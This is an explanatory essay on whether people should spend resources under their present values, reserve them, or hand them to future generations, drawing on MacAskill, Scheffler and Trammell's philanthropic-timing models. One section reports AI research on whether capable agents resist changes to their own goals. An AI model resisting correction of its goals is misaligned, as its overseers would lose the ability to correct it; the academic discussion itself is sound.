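# Acting on one's present values or deferring to future agents

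## The question and a simple way to compare the answers

People who control money, time or power can use it themselves or leave some of it to people who will live after them. Those later people will probably know more and want different things. This raises the question of how far people should act on the values they have now and how far they should let later people decide. The question belongs to ethics and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true.

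The philosopher William MacAskill uses the Victorians to illustrate the question in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. MacAskill suggests that the Victorians may have understood very little about how to improve the long-run future, even by their own values. People in a later century would have done it better, but to serve different values. A Victorian who foresaw this might still have chosen to act rather than pass the resources on, or might have saved the money in what MacAskill calls a "Victorian-values foundation", which would make grants later.

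According to MacAskill, whether that Victorian would be making a mistake depends on what values are. If the good is whatever a person happens to want, the Victorian's choice looks reasonable. But if there are truths about value to discover, later generations may have discovered some of them, which gives the Victorian a reason to let them decide. MacAskill leans towards this second position, or towards a more refined subjectivism that has a similar effect.

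### Two meanings of "act now"

The phrase "act now" covers two separate decisions, when to use resources and whose values will govern their use. The Victorian-values foundation waits, but it follows Victorian values throughout. A donor can do the opposite and spend everything this year while following someone else's judgement about what is worthwhile, as people do when they give to whatever their church recommends, against their own inclination. So an argument for waiting does not by itself show that anyone should set their present values aside.

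That leaves three main options for someone with resources today:

- Spending now: using the resources at once for what one presently values.
- Reserving: keeping the resources for later use under one's present values, as the Victorian-values foundation would.
- Handing over: passing the resources to later agents to use as they judge best.

Handing over is a form of deferring. Deferring means letting another agent, or one's later self, decide what to do, even where their judgement departs from one's present values.

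### How much good a unit of resources can do

To choose between the options, a person needs a measure of how much good resources do at different times. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, uses a measure he calls influentialness, which is the expected good a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at a given time. Expected good is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. MacAskill leaves investment out of the definition so that the concept can help people choose between spending and investing.

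Influentialness depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of humanity but had no way of knowing it. In MacAskill's terms, that person lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because they could not have turned resources into a large amount of expected good. An opportunity still counts if it goes unused, so someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics was highly influential even if they did nothing.

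In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen found parts of the definition unclear. If influentialness measures the good that people *can* do, then mistaken moral beliefs should not reduce it, because they only make people less likely to choose the best option. MacAskill also says that the probabilities in the calculation are our own, but his argument that past people had little influence rests on what *they* did not know. Mogensen considers a repair in which we imagine a past person trying to do the most good, use that person's beliefs to work out what they would choose, and use our beliefs to judge how good the choice would be.

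The repair also works for later people. A Victorian deciding whether to leave us a fortune has to predict what we would do with it, given our beliefs and aims, and then judge the result. The dispute about deferring is over which standard to use in that judgment.

Mogensen also argues that a fair comparison has to value all the options from the moment of decision, because the choice anyone faces is between spending now and investing now. Suppose that the good done by direct spending and the good done by investing have grown at exactly the same pace over the centuries. The upward trend would then give nobody a reason to save.

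MacAskill first used the concept to argue that the present is probably not the most influential time, and that people who want to help others impartially should therefore mostly invest. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that progress in AI had changed his mind, and he called the next five or ten years "a special time". He still sees a case for waiting, but over a much shorter period. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss holding back most philanthropic money until AI begins to improve very rapidly. Even over this shorter wait, they worry about value drift, a change in values that the earlier agent would not endorse as learning. One remedy they discuss is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution,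 which is close to the Victorian's idea.

### Three ways in which later people may differ

MacAskill's 2019 essay separates three things that may change over time: science and technology, including the ability to turn resources into things people want; social science, including the ability to predict the long-run effects of an action; and values. He thinks people are clearly getting better at technology and prediction, but he says it is more contentious whether their values are improving.

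The gains in technology and prediction can be very large. As MacAskill points out in the later chapter, nobody in the 1920s could have supplied cheap life-saving medicines to the world's poorest people, because the technology did not exist. By the 1970s it did, and some uses of it, such as the eradication of smallpox, did an enormous amount of good for the money. He also gives the earlier example of a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw. Without modern physics, biology or social science, such a person could hardly have made a reasonable guess about how to influence the distant future.

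Better technology and better prediction help with almost any aim. Victorians who wanted to send missionaries abroad or end child labour would have achieved more per pound with modern communications and statistics. Such advances therefore give people a reason to wait, whatever they think is valuable. They give much less reason to hand the decision over to future agents, because the trustees of a foundation committed to Victorian values could use the new science too.

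A difference in values separates reserving from handing over, and it is the only one of these differences that makes the view of value decisive. Suppose later people reject something the Victorian values. If values depend only on a person's present preferences, the Victorian has learned only that later people will want something else, but if there is a truth about value, the change might be a discovery. MacAskill counts the rejection of slavery and of judicial torture since 1600 as moral progress, though it would take separate evidence to show whether such changes reflect knowledge or only a difference in values.

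People can easily mistake a disagreement about facts for a disagreement about values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about ethics, gives the example of two people who may have identical values but disagree about legalising euthanasia, only because they expect different consequences from it. Similarly, a later generation that reverses one of our policies may share our aims but know more about what the policy does. A person who wants to know whether handing decisions to later people would sacrifice their own values therefore has to ask why those people would decide differently.

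### Three views of what is good

Simple subjectivism is the view that what is good, relative to an agent, is what that agent now prefers. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* notes that some subjectivists think only a person's current desires give that person reasons, while others think rationality requires people to take account of reasons they will have later. The simple subjectivist counts only current desires, so even an agent's own future self has a different standard if that future self comes to want something else.

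Idealising subjectivism is the view that what is good, relative to an agent, is what the agent would want after some improved process of reflection, such as one that supplied all the relevant facts or removed errors of reasoning. *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes the general family of views, on which what you should do depends on your contingent patterns of care and concern, suitably idealised. A person can then be wrong about what is good relative to them, which a simple subjectivist can accept only when the mistake is about means. Whether they are wrong depends on how they themselves would reflect. Someone who started from different concerns might reflect just as well and reach different conclusions.

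Moral realism is the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone's attitudes, so that everyone can be mistaken about them. This definition is a little stronger than some philosophers require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true, but only some accounts add that the facts are independent of human thought. The present question needs that addition because a simple subjectivist could accept the rest. They could agree that "this is good" reports a fact about the speaker's preferences and is often true, but not that everyone might be wrong about what is good.

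The independence requirement also needs care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes the worry that it rules out realism too easily, because the moral status of an act usually does depend on minds in some way, through the agent's intention or the pleasure and pain that follow. A realist can accept this and still claim that the badness of pain, a mental event, does not depend on whether anyone thinks it is bad.

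A simple subjectivist would see no mistake in the Victorian's preferring the foundation to handing over, provided the foundation is a good way to get what the Victorian wants. An idealising subjectivist would ask whether this particular Victorian would come to want what we want if better informed and reasoning more carefully. A realist would ask whether we are closer than the Victorian to the truth about what is good.

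MacAskill's essay uses the phrase "idiosyncratic values" for the values that a subjectivist might prefer to act on. Values are idiosyncratic in this sense when an agent regards them as its own and not as correct for everyone, so well-informed others may not share them. They need not be selfish, rare or irrational, though the word may suggest otherwise. Someone may care above all about the suffering of strangers and still regard this as a personal commitment. Nearly everyone in a society could have the same idiosyncratic values, and a person can hold them consistently, after long thought and with the facts right.

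Realists can have attachments of this sort too, so believing in moral truth does not on its own make someone willing to defer. Forethought illustrates this with an imagined woman called Alice. She might want to help the poor and believe that doing so is best, but carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and be ready to change course. Other people's greater moral knowledge gives her a motive to put them in charge only if she wants to do whatever is best.

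### A comparison in numbers

MacAskill's chapter compares the two options with a small calculation. Suppose you have one unit of resources, and you think you have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for it and some future person has an 80% chance. If the right decision is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, the expected value is 0.6 if you decide and 0.8 if they do. You should therefore pass the resources on, and you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to do so. Economists call this value-of-information analysis. They normally apply it to one person who might learn something before deciding, and MacAskill extends it to resources that pass between people.

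He allows for changing opportunities in the same way. Suppose your best option today is worth 1. If a future person has an even chance of a best option worth 2 or one worth 0.5, the expected value of passing the resources on is 1.25, so you should pass them on. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65, so you should spend the resources yourself. In general, he says, you can think of later people as "machines for converting resources into good outcomes", and should pass resources to those who will convert them better, as judged by your own values.

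"By one's own lights" covers two questions at once. A later person may be more likely to succeed at what they are trying to do, and what they are trying to do may be better or worse. MacAskill's 80% chance of deciding rightly combines the two. The following comparison, an illustration devised for this reference and built on his example, keeps them apart:

- Spending now is worth *p* × *m*.
- Handing over is worth *g* × *q* × *n*.
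- Reserving is worth *g* × *q* × *m*.

Here *p* is the chance of achieving the chosen aim now, and *q* is the chance of achieving the chosen aim later. The letters *m* and *n* stand for how good the present and later aims are, by whatever standard a view of value accepts. Finally, *g* is growth net of losses, or the amount available later for each unit set aside today.

Suppose *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.8, as in MacAskill's example, and *g* = 1, so that resources neither grow nor shrink. For a simple subjectivist, *m* equals 1 by definition, because the present aim is the standard. Suppose later people's aims are worth half as much by that standard, so *n* = 0.5. A realist wants whatever is best, so *m* is not 1 by definition. The realist in this example suspects that present aims fall well short of what is best, and estimates *m* at 0.5 and *n* at 0.7.

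| Option | Simple subjectivist (*m* = 1, *n* = 0.5) | Realist (*m* = 0.5, *n* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending now | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Handing over | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Reserving | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The simple subjectivist does best by reserving. Spending at once comes second because it gives up the better chance of success that later knowledge would bring. The difference is 0.2, as in MacAskill's calculation. Handing over comes last. For the realist, handing over comes first and spending at once comes last. Each column measures value by a different standard, so the figures can't be compared across columns, and only the order within a column is meaningful.

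Subjectivists, who care only about their present values, ought to act on them immediately only if waiting would lose enough of the reserve's value, although the Victorian case can suggest that they always should. With these numbers, spending now beats reserving when *g* falls below 0.75, meaning that the reserve is expected to lose more than a quarter of its value before anyone uses it. Such losses can happen if trustees neglect or abandon the founder's purpose, but the possible gains are much larger. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning 5% a year after inflation would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years, and that a fund growing one percentage point faster than the world economy would increase its share of that economy about sevenfold. The table sets *g* to 1 to keep growth from swamping the other factors, not as a forecast.

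In the formula, the choice between reserving and handing over depends on values, because *g* and *q* appear in both options and cancel. Handing over is better when *n* is greater than *m* and worse when *n* is less. A simple subjectivist can therefore never prefer handing over on these terms, since no later aim can score above 1. A realist can prefer either option. A realist who expects morals to decay will set *n* below *m* and reserve, so a realist should hand over only if they also believe that later people's aims will be better.

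Some later aims may be harmful by the standard in question. If a Victorian thinks later people would use the money for evil, *n* is negative. A higher *q* then makes handing over the money worse, because more capable people do more harm when their aims are bad.

The comparison is crude. It assumes that reserved and handed-over resources have the same growth and the same chance of success, although trustees tied to an old purpose may do less well than people who are free to choose their own. It also assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing and that each extra unit does as much good as the last. For a very large fund, the comparison would need a term for diminishing returns, like the one in the model of philanthropic timing that MacAskill borrows from the economist Philip Trammell. If an opportunity will soon disappear, *q* must be lower, because whoever holds the resources later will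 be less likely to achieve the aim.

An idealising subjectivist does not belong in any one column of the table. For them, *m* measures how closely their present aims match what they would want after reflection, and it may be well below 1. But *n* measures how closely later people's aims match what the subjectivist would want after reflection, and those people may have started from quite different concerns. Forethought argues that reflection may lead different people in very different directions even if none of them makes an empirical or conceptual mistake. A Victorian who took this view could agree that later people had reasoned better than any Victorian and still put *n* below *m*.

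## The case for acting on present values

A Victorian who declines to leave a fortune to a wiser but different generation can defend the decision with a short argument. It assumes simple subjectivism:

1. What I have reason to bring about depends only on what I now value.
2. Later agents will value other things.
3. Later agents will use their better knowledge to pursue what they value.
4. So their better knowledge gives me, by itself, no reason to hand my resources over to them.

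Suppose the Victorian wants above all to fund missionaries. People a century later will know far more about languages, transport and persuasion, but if they have no wish to make converts, they will use this knowledge and the Victorian's money for other purposes. By premise 1, the Victorian has a reason to give them the money only if the gift would bring about something the Victorian values. Their greater knowledge does not make that more likely.

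The words "by itself" matter because values usually overlap. The same Victorian probably also wants fewer children to die of disease, and later people want that too and can do much more about it. Because they share this aim, their knowledge is a reason to hand over some of the money. The argument is strongest for the values that later people will drop.

Realists reject premise 1 because they think that what is good gives the Victorian reasons whether or not the Victorian cares about it. They may also object that premise 3 treats knowledge as a means to fixed aims, when later people's knowledge may include which aims are worth having. In a comment under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill considers the possibility that longtermism, the view that our effects on the very long-run future matter most, is mistaken and that later people will recognise this. He counts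 this possibility as some reason to pass resources on, though he adds that a subjectivist might not, and that later people's morality might go wrong.

Idealising subjectivists also reject premise 1, because it appeals to what I value now rather than what I would value after reflection. People who think that a person's future wishes already count reject it too.

Other opponents can accept premise 1. Someone who expects values to converge denies premise 2, because they think later people will want what I would want once everyone has the facts and has thought carefully. Premise 3 fails where later agents have agreed to serve an earlier person's aims, as the executor of a will does.

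### Protecting one's aims from change

Premise 1 also gives people a reason to care about what they will want later. A donor who still wants to fund missions in ten years is more likely to fund them than one who has lost interest. An agent therefore usually has an instrumental reason to keep its final aims, those it pursues for their own sake, from changing. This reason does not apply to aims adopted only as means. If the donor learns that schools make more converts than sermons, he or she should switch to schools.

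Much of the recent work on this question comes from people who study artificial intelligence and want to know whether almost any capable agent would resist changes to its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that instrumental rationality biases even these agents towards preserving their desires, though a bias allows for exceptions.

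In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have, but not to keep those goals. An agent that abandons a goal fails to achieve it only after the goal is no longer its own. They conclude that the agent never neglects the means to a goal it has. Defending the paper on the forum LessWrong, Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and claims only that dropping it is not irrational.

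A critic in that discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks she would be irrational not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and would knowingly be skipping a step she needs to get one.

Whether an agent protects its present values depends on how it scores the future. Let *V*<sub>now</sub> be the agent's present values, *V*<sub>t</sub> its values at a later time *t*, and *s*<sub>t</sub> the state of the world at *t*. An agent that maximises the sum of *V*<sub>now</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>) judges every future state by its present values, so it will usually protect them. If it instead maximises the sum of *V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>), it judges each state by the values it will hold at the time and, as another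 participant points out, would like to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. Premise 1 commits the simple subjectivist to scoring by *V*<sub>now</sub>, and so to the critic's view of Marian.

Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, their point matters little for bequests. Marian no longer has her goal by the time she fails at it, but a Victorian who signs money over to people with other aims still has the original aim while signing, and may keep it until death.

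People do not always have reason to protect their present aims from change. Some aims concern one's own later wishes or values. A person may want their wishes at seventy to be satisfied, whatever those turn out to be, or may want to become more compassionate. People who decide to have a child often expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they feel little for children yet, and they welcome the change. Preventing that change would defeat one of their present aims.

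Agents can also gain by giving up some control. A donor might leave money to a university on condition that it maintains a chapel. The university's later governors can use most of the money as they judge best, and the donor gets a chapel that they might not have been able to secure alone. An agent may also benefit from a change in its own values, if others will cooperate only with someone who sincerely cares about keeping agreements. Bargains with later people are fragile, though, because a dead donor cannot enforce them and must rely on an institution to do so.

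### Whether now is a special time

MacAskill concedes something to the subjectivist about timing. One of his arguments against thinking that we live at the most influential time starts from a very low prior, the probability he assigns before looking at evidence about the present century. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he takes a trillion years as a rough limit on how long civilisation could last and gives it a 0.01% chance of reaching that limit. This gives civilisation an expected lifespan of a million centuries. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if only the first tenth of them are candidates.

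Raising the probability that we live at the most important time ever from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would take evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. MacAskill suggests that our evidence may be at most 100 times as likely. He also finds the claim fishy. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if we seem to live at the most important time ever, we may most likely have reasoned badly.

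He then says that a simple subjectivist should find the claim much less improbable, because a person's idiosyncratic values physically exist only now. The 2019 essay ranks times by when you would prefer an altruist to receive an extra unit of resources. If you judge by your present values, you will seldom prefer to give it to an altruist who will pursue different ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million centuries and that altruists with your values live in only ten of them. You hold those values, so you must live in one of the ten. With no further information, the chance that yours is the best century for promoting them is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in a million. If people hold your values only in this century, then this century is certain to be the best one. The coincidence also stops being fishy, because you chose the standard by looking at what you care about now.

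However, every generation can say the same about its own values, even if it has little idea how to promote them, which limits the concession's significance. The concession also does not support the idea that this century will settle the fate of civilisation, through extinction or value lock-in, a point after which the values then in control persist indefinitely. MacAskill assigns a low prior to this idea. "The only time" is also an exaggeration for most people, since few of us have values that nobody will hold in fifty years.

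Some critics of the prior do not rely on subjectivism. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a prior that favours early centuries, because an event such as extinction prevents any later event of that kind. His prior gives this century a probability of 2.5% or 5%. MacAskill later rejects the proposal, partly because the answer depends heavily on which group of people one counts. If Ord is right, even an impartial altruist can believe the present is special without extraordinary evidence.

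### When few people share a value

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that founding a field such as population ethics does much more good per person than expanding it by 1% once it has grown. He concluded that extra resources would add little in a world where everyone had correct values and knew how to act on them.

MacAskill's reply extends the argument to unusual values. He says that someone who gets extraordinary satisfaction from bread and potatoes gets more out of a regular salary than other people do. He is more inclined to believe that a group has extraordinary impact if the explanation is that it has unusual values than if the explanation is that it has greater insight.

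The reasoning depends on diminishing returns. Suppose that spending *S* on a cause does log *S* units of good, so that one more unit of spending adds about 1/*S*. If other people already spend 1,000 units on your cause, your unit adds about a thousandth of a unit of good. If they spend only 10, it adds about a tenth, or a hundred times as much. People with rare values often find that nobody else has taken the cheap opportunities to promote those values. Their money then goes further toward what they care about than the same sum does for someone with common values.

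Holding a rare value helps only if it keeps down the price of what a person wants. An admirer of a forgotten painter can buy the pictures cheaply, but someone who wants to keep a block of central London empty has to outbid everyone who wants to use it. A value can also have too few supporters. MacAskill notes that most projects have fixed costs and economies of scale, so the first resources spent on a neglected cause may achieve almost nothing.

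Scarcity can also favour saving. If a value will be even rarer in 150 years, resources kept for it may do more good then. MacAskill makes this point about concern for the long-run future: if that concern has nearly died out by then, people who saved and found heirs who share it will have an outsized effect. Scarcity is a reason to keep resources with people who share the value, whenever it is best to spend them.

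### Attachment without subjectivism

A person can give weight to present values without being a subjectivist. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends such a view in *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018). Many philosophers ground concern for future people in beneficence, a general principle of promoting welfare, and then look for a theory that ranks possible populations from better to worse. Scheffler thinks this approach misrepresents our concern and overlooks many of our reasons for it. He describes reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity, which all depend on what we already value. Without such attachments, he thinks, it is unclear how much reason we would have to care whether humanity survives.

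On Scheffler's account, to value something is to believe that it is valuable, to be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and to be disposed to see reasons to act on its behalf. You may think that many antique rugs are equally fine and still value the one that has been in your family for generations, which gives you reasons to look after it that you do not have for the others. This sort of attachment requires acquaintance, so nobody can be attached in this way to things that do not yet exist.

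Scheffler draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose you can either add something worth 5 units without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. The total rises by 5 in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. Cohen thought any sane person has some reason to avoid the destruction.

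Someone attached to a language, a forest or a religious tradition has a reason to provide for it, even if later people would replace it with something slightly better. That reason does not depend on its being the best thing available, so later people's better judgement about what is best does not remove it. A realist can accept this, because attachment in Scheffler's sense includes a belief that the thing is valuable, and that belief can be false.

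Scheffler's view supports less control over the future than simple subjectivism does. He wants our successors to flourish, and he thinks a conservative disposition is compatible with change and with creating new things. Anyone who also wants later people to flourish has a reason to leave them room to form their own attachments.

In a critical review of Scheffler's book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves complains that he points out only that future generations already matter to us, whereas the usual account tries to show that they should matter. This is a serious problem if the aim is to persuade someone who lacks such attachments, but less of a problem for a person who has them, has thought about them and sees no reason to give them up.

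### Error, bigotry and accidents of birth

Simple subjectivism has trouble explaining moral error. A man who despised foreigners at twenty and is ashamed of it at fifty usually means that he was wrong, not that his preferences have changed. But under simple subjectivism, his contempt was not a mistake relative to his younger self if he had his facts right.

The subjectivist can explain part of what the man means. Contempt for foreigners often rests on false beliefs about them, and the man can condemn his younger self by his present values. But on the subjectivist's view, he cannot suspect that his present values are mistaken in the same way if he is missing no facts. That suspicion is one of the main reasons a person would defer, and anyone who takes it seriously has already given up premise 1. The subjectivist can only reply that they do not share it. The objection therefore succeeds against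 simple subjectivism as an account of how most people think about their values, though it does not show that the suspicion is ever correct.

The four-step argument would also have justified past bigots in entrenching their views. MacAskill points out that Europeans in 1600 thought women and people of other races and religions had lesser moral standing than European Christian men, and that violence against heretics was common. If the argument is sound, a rich persecutor of that time could reasonably have endowed a fund to punish heretics for ever.

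Subjectivists should accept that the fund is reasonable relative to the persecutor's values. This concedes little, because they can still disapprove of the fund, and our own values give us strong reason to seize the money. Realism might not have stopped him either. A persecutor who believed in moral truth would probably have thought he already knew it, and would have expected later tolerance to be a decline. But a realist persecutor who had doubts would have had a reason to hold back, while simple subjectivism gives him one only if he happens to care about being right.

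The subjectivist cannot easily solve this problem with a bargain between generations. We are glad that people in 1600 failed to bind us to their values, and our successors may be glad that we failed to do the same to them. But our restraint cannot reward people who are dead, so each generation would have to give up control without getting anything in return from the one before.

The last objection is that a person's values are an accident of birth. A Victorian would have had different values if born in 1600 or 2100, so it may seem arbitrary to let them decide what happens to a fortune. But later people's values are accidents of birth too, so the objection gives no reason to prefer theirs. We also meet our friends by chance, and this does not weaken our reasons to help them. Subjectivists think only that people have to start from their own values, not that those values have authority over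 anyone else.

Accidents of birth give people more reason to doubt their values when they take those values to be correct. If you would have believed the opposite had you grown up elsewhere, that is some evidence that you did not form your belief by responding to the truth. This evidence does not count against a commitment you never regarded as true for everyone.

The four-step argument therefore holds for aims that a person would keep even after learning that something else was better, as Forethought's Alice might keep helping the poor. Few people have only aims like that. Suppose a gamble offered a one-in-a-thousand chance of arranging the whole future exactly as you would like, and human extinction otherwise. If nearly everything you care about depended on your own values prevailing, you should prefer the gamble to a future run by people who do not share them. Most people would presumably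 refuse it, because they also want others to be alive and happy, whatever else those others value. Premise 2 is largely false for aims like these, and even a simple subjectivist has some reason to trust later people with the money.

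## Setting resources aside under present values

Handing money to later people will usually fail to serve aims they drop, but spending it all now gives up the benefit of what people learn later. Reserving money for a present aim is meant to avoid both losses. Like the founder of MacAskill's Victorian-values foundation, a Victorian who wants to fund missionaries can invest the money, bind trustees to the purpose of making converts, and let them choose the means, since they will have better information. In 1880 the trustees might print Bibles, and in 1980 their successors might buy airtime on the radio.

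MacAskill also describes a version without a deed or a court, in which people pass their resources to younger people who share their values, and those people later do the same. He counts time spent persuading others to share an aim as investment too, because it builds up resources for that aim. In either version, the resources have to grow and the people who hold them have to stay loyal to the purpose.

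### Growth and losses

After 200 years of growing at 5% a year, MacAskill's fund is about 17,000 times as large and has about seven times its original share of the world economy. The size of the fund matters more if the founder wants to buy vaccines, which need not cost more in a richer world. Buying land in London or winning elections means competing with everyone else's money, so for those goals the share matters more.

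Both figures assume that the fund survives and keeps its purpose, but war, fraud or confiscation can destroy a fund, and trustees can divert it to another purpose. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance *h* that one of these things happens, and that the fund then contributes nothing more to the founder's purpose. The expected multiple after 200 years is (1.05 × (1 − *h*))<sup>200</sup>.

| Yearly chance of loss | Chance of lasting 200 years | Expected size (start = 1) | Expected share of the economy (start = 1) |
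|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 17,000 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 6,300 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 13% | 2,300 | 1 |
| 3% | 0.2% | 39 | 0.02 |
| 4.8% | 0.005% | 1 | 0.0004 |

A 3% yearly chance of loss cuts the expected multiple from about 17,000 to about 39. At about 4.8%, the losses cancel the growth, and the founder can expect no more than the original sum. If the founder cares about the fund's share of the economy, a loss rate of only 1% is enough to cancel the expected gain in that share.

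These averages depend on the few funds that survive. At a 3% loss rate, about one fund in 440 lasts 200 years, so the average of 39 comes from hundreds of failures and one enormous success. A fund has slightly less than an even chance of surviving even one 25-year generation of trustees. Splitting the money among a hundred independent funds would leave the average result unchanged, but give about a 20% chance that at least one lasted the 200 years.

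The table also counts a fund that changes its purpose as a total loss, which is too harsh for most founders. In the earlier comparison, the simple subjectivist thought later people's aims were worth half as much as their own. Suppose the money is safe but the trustees may change its purpose. At a 3% yearly rate of change, this founder should expect more than 8,000 times the original value, because a fund that has drifted is still huge and does half as much good per pound. A founder who thinks later people will use the money for evil should expect an enormous harm instead. Founders therefore need to estimate how bad the new purpose would be, as well as the rate of drift.

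Another objection is that money can grow without trustees. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* describes a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people immediately. If they invest it at 7% a year, they and their heirs will have $8.68 trillion after a century. This is a good reply to the claim that compound growth is a benefit of holding money back. But the recipients will also decide how to use the money, which is a loss for a donor with an unusual aim, though not for one who wants poor people to be richer.

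### How fast to spend

A founder does not have to choose between spending everything and saving everything. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard economic model of how to spread spending over time. Its terms are:

- *B*: the size of the fund at the start.
- *r*: the yearly rate of return on the fund.
- *δ*: the yearly discount rate, or how much less a given amount of good counts for each year of delay.
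- *γ*: how quickly returns diminish. The higher it is, the faster the value of an extra pound falls as spending rises.
- *α*: the best share of the fund to spend each year.

Spending at a rate *x* does *x*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>/(1 − *γ*) units of good, or log *x* units when *γ* is 1. The founder wants the largest discounted total over all future time that *B* and its returns can pay for. The solution is to spend a constant share of whatever the fund then contains:

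*α* = (*rγ* − *r* + *δ*) / *γ*

When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic returns), the two terms in *r* cancel and *α* equals *δ*. The best share of the fund to spend each year is then the discount rate, whatever the fund earns.

With logarithmic returns, the founder should spend a share *δ* of the fund each year, whatever rate *r* the fund earns. When spending is *x*, an extra pound adds 1/*x* units of good. A pound saved for *t* years grows to *e*<sup>*rt*</sup> pounds, and good done at that time counts for *e*<sup>−*δt*</sup> as much. The founder should move money between dates until the last pound saved or spent does equal good at each date, after allowing for growth and discounting. This requires spending to grow at a rate of *r* − *δ*. The fund must grow at the same rate to keep up with spending, and since it earns *r*, this leaves *δ* to spend. A higher return doesn't justify saving a larger share,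 because it provides more pounds later but proportionally reduces the good each one does.

Suppose a fund of £1 million earns 5%. At a discount rate of 0.5%, it should spend about £5,000 in the first year and will then grow by about 4.5% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, it should spend about £100,000 and will shrink by about 5% a year. Even a founder this impatient keeps most of the money past the first year. Under the assumption used in the table above, that every pound does the same amount of good, the best plan is always to spend everything or nothing, and at a 10% discount rate it is to spend everything.

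The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If *γ* is 2, a founder who discounts at 0.5% should spend 2.75% a year from a fund that earns 5%, because large sums later would do little extra good. If *γ* is one half, the model has no best spending rate for a founder who discounts at less than 2.5%. Any positive rate does worse than a lower positive rate, but never spending is worst of all.

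A founder can discount the future without caring less about later people. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay from 2020, uses the same model and bases *δ* on four possibilities: money becomes useless, for example because humanity goes extinct; someone seizes the fund; its holders abandon the aim; or the opportunities get better or worse. The essay estimates a rate of 0.5% to 2.3% a year for institutions before including changes in opportunities, which it suggests could move the rate by as much as ten percentage points in either direction. The total may be negative for a cause that people are still learning a lot about, and the founder should then mostly wait until the learning slows. The essay describes its figures as extremely preliminary guesses, and the range for opportunities is wide enough to support almost any policy.

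All this assumes that nobody else pays for the cause. Trammell's own contribution is to analyze two funders who care about the same cause when one is more patient. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything afterwards, even if their discount rates differ only slightly. The impatient funder gains from this because they can spend faster now, knowing that the other will provide for later years.

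How long the patient funder should wait depends on how much money other funders have for the same cause. In a forum discussion, *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell suggests about fifty years for someone whose narrow cause has one other funder, of the same size and with ordinary impatience. A fund that aims to increase human consumption in general might have to wait about a thousand years. He adds that the fund would probably never reach that point, but that waiting would still do the most good on average. Someone whose values hardly anyone shares has no other funders to wait for and can spend a steady share from the start.

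US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, so a fund that earns 5% after inflation at best stays about the same size. Trammell finds that for a very patient funder with a small share of the money in its field, a minimum payout can be almost as bad as having the state take all its assets.

### What has happened to real funds

In *Codicil to his Will* (June 1789), the American statesman Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to married tradesmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would hold £131,000 after a hundred years. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works of their choice and lend out the rest for another hundred years, after which he expected it to reach £4,061,000. He left that sum to the city and the state without conditions,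 "not presuming to carry my views farther".

The historian Bruce Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, found that the two funds were worth $6.5 million together in 1991, against the $36 million that Franklin's forecast implied. Over 200 years, that shortfall corresponds to annual growth of roughly 4.1% instead of 5%. The money lasted well, but the managers in both cities failed to keep lending it to artisans, as Franklin had intended, when apprenticeship declined and factories replaced workshops. According to Mental Floss' *200-year-old gift from Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia*, Boston's fund lent to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990.

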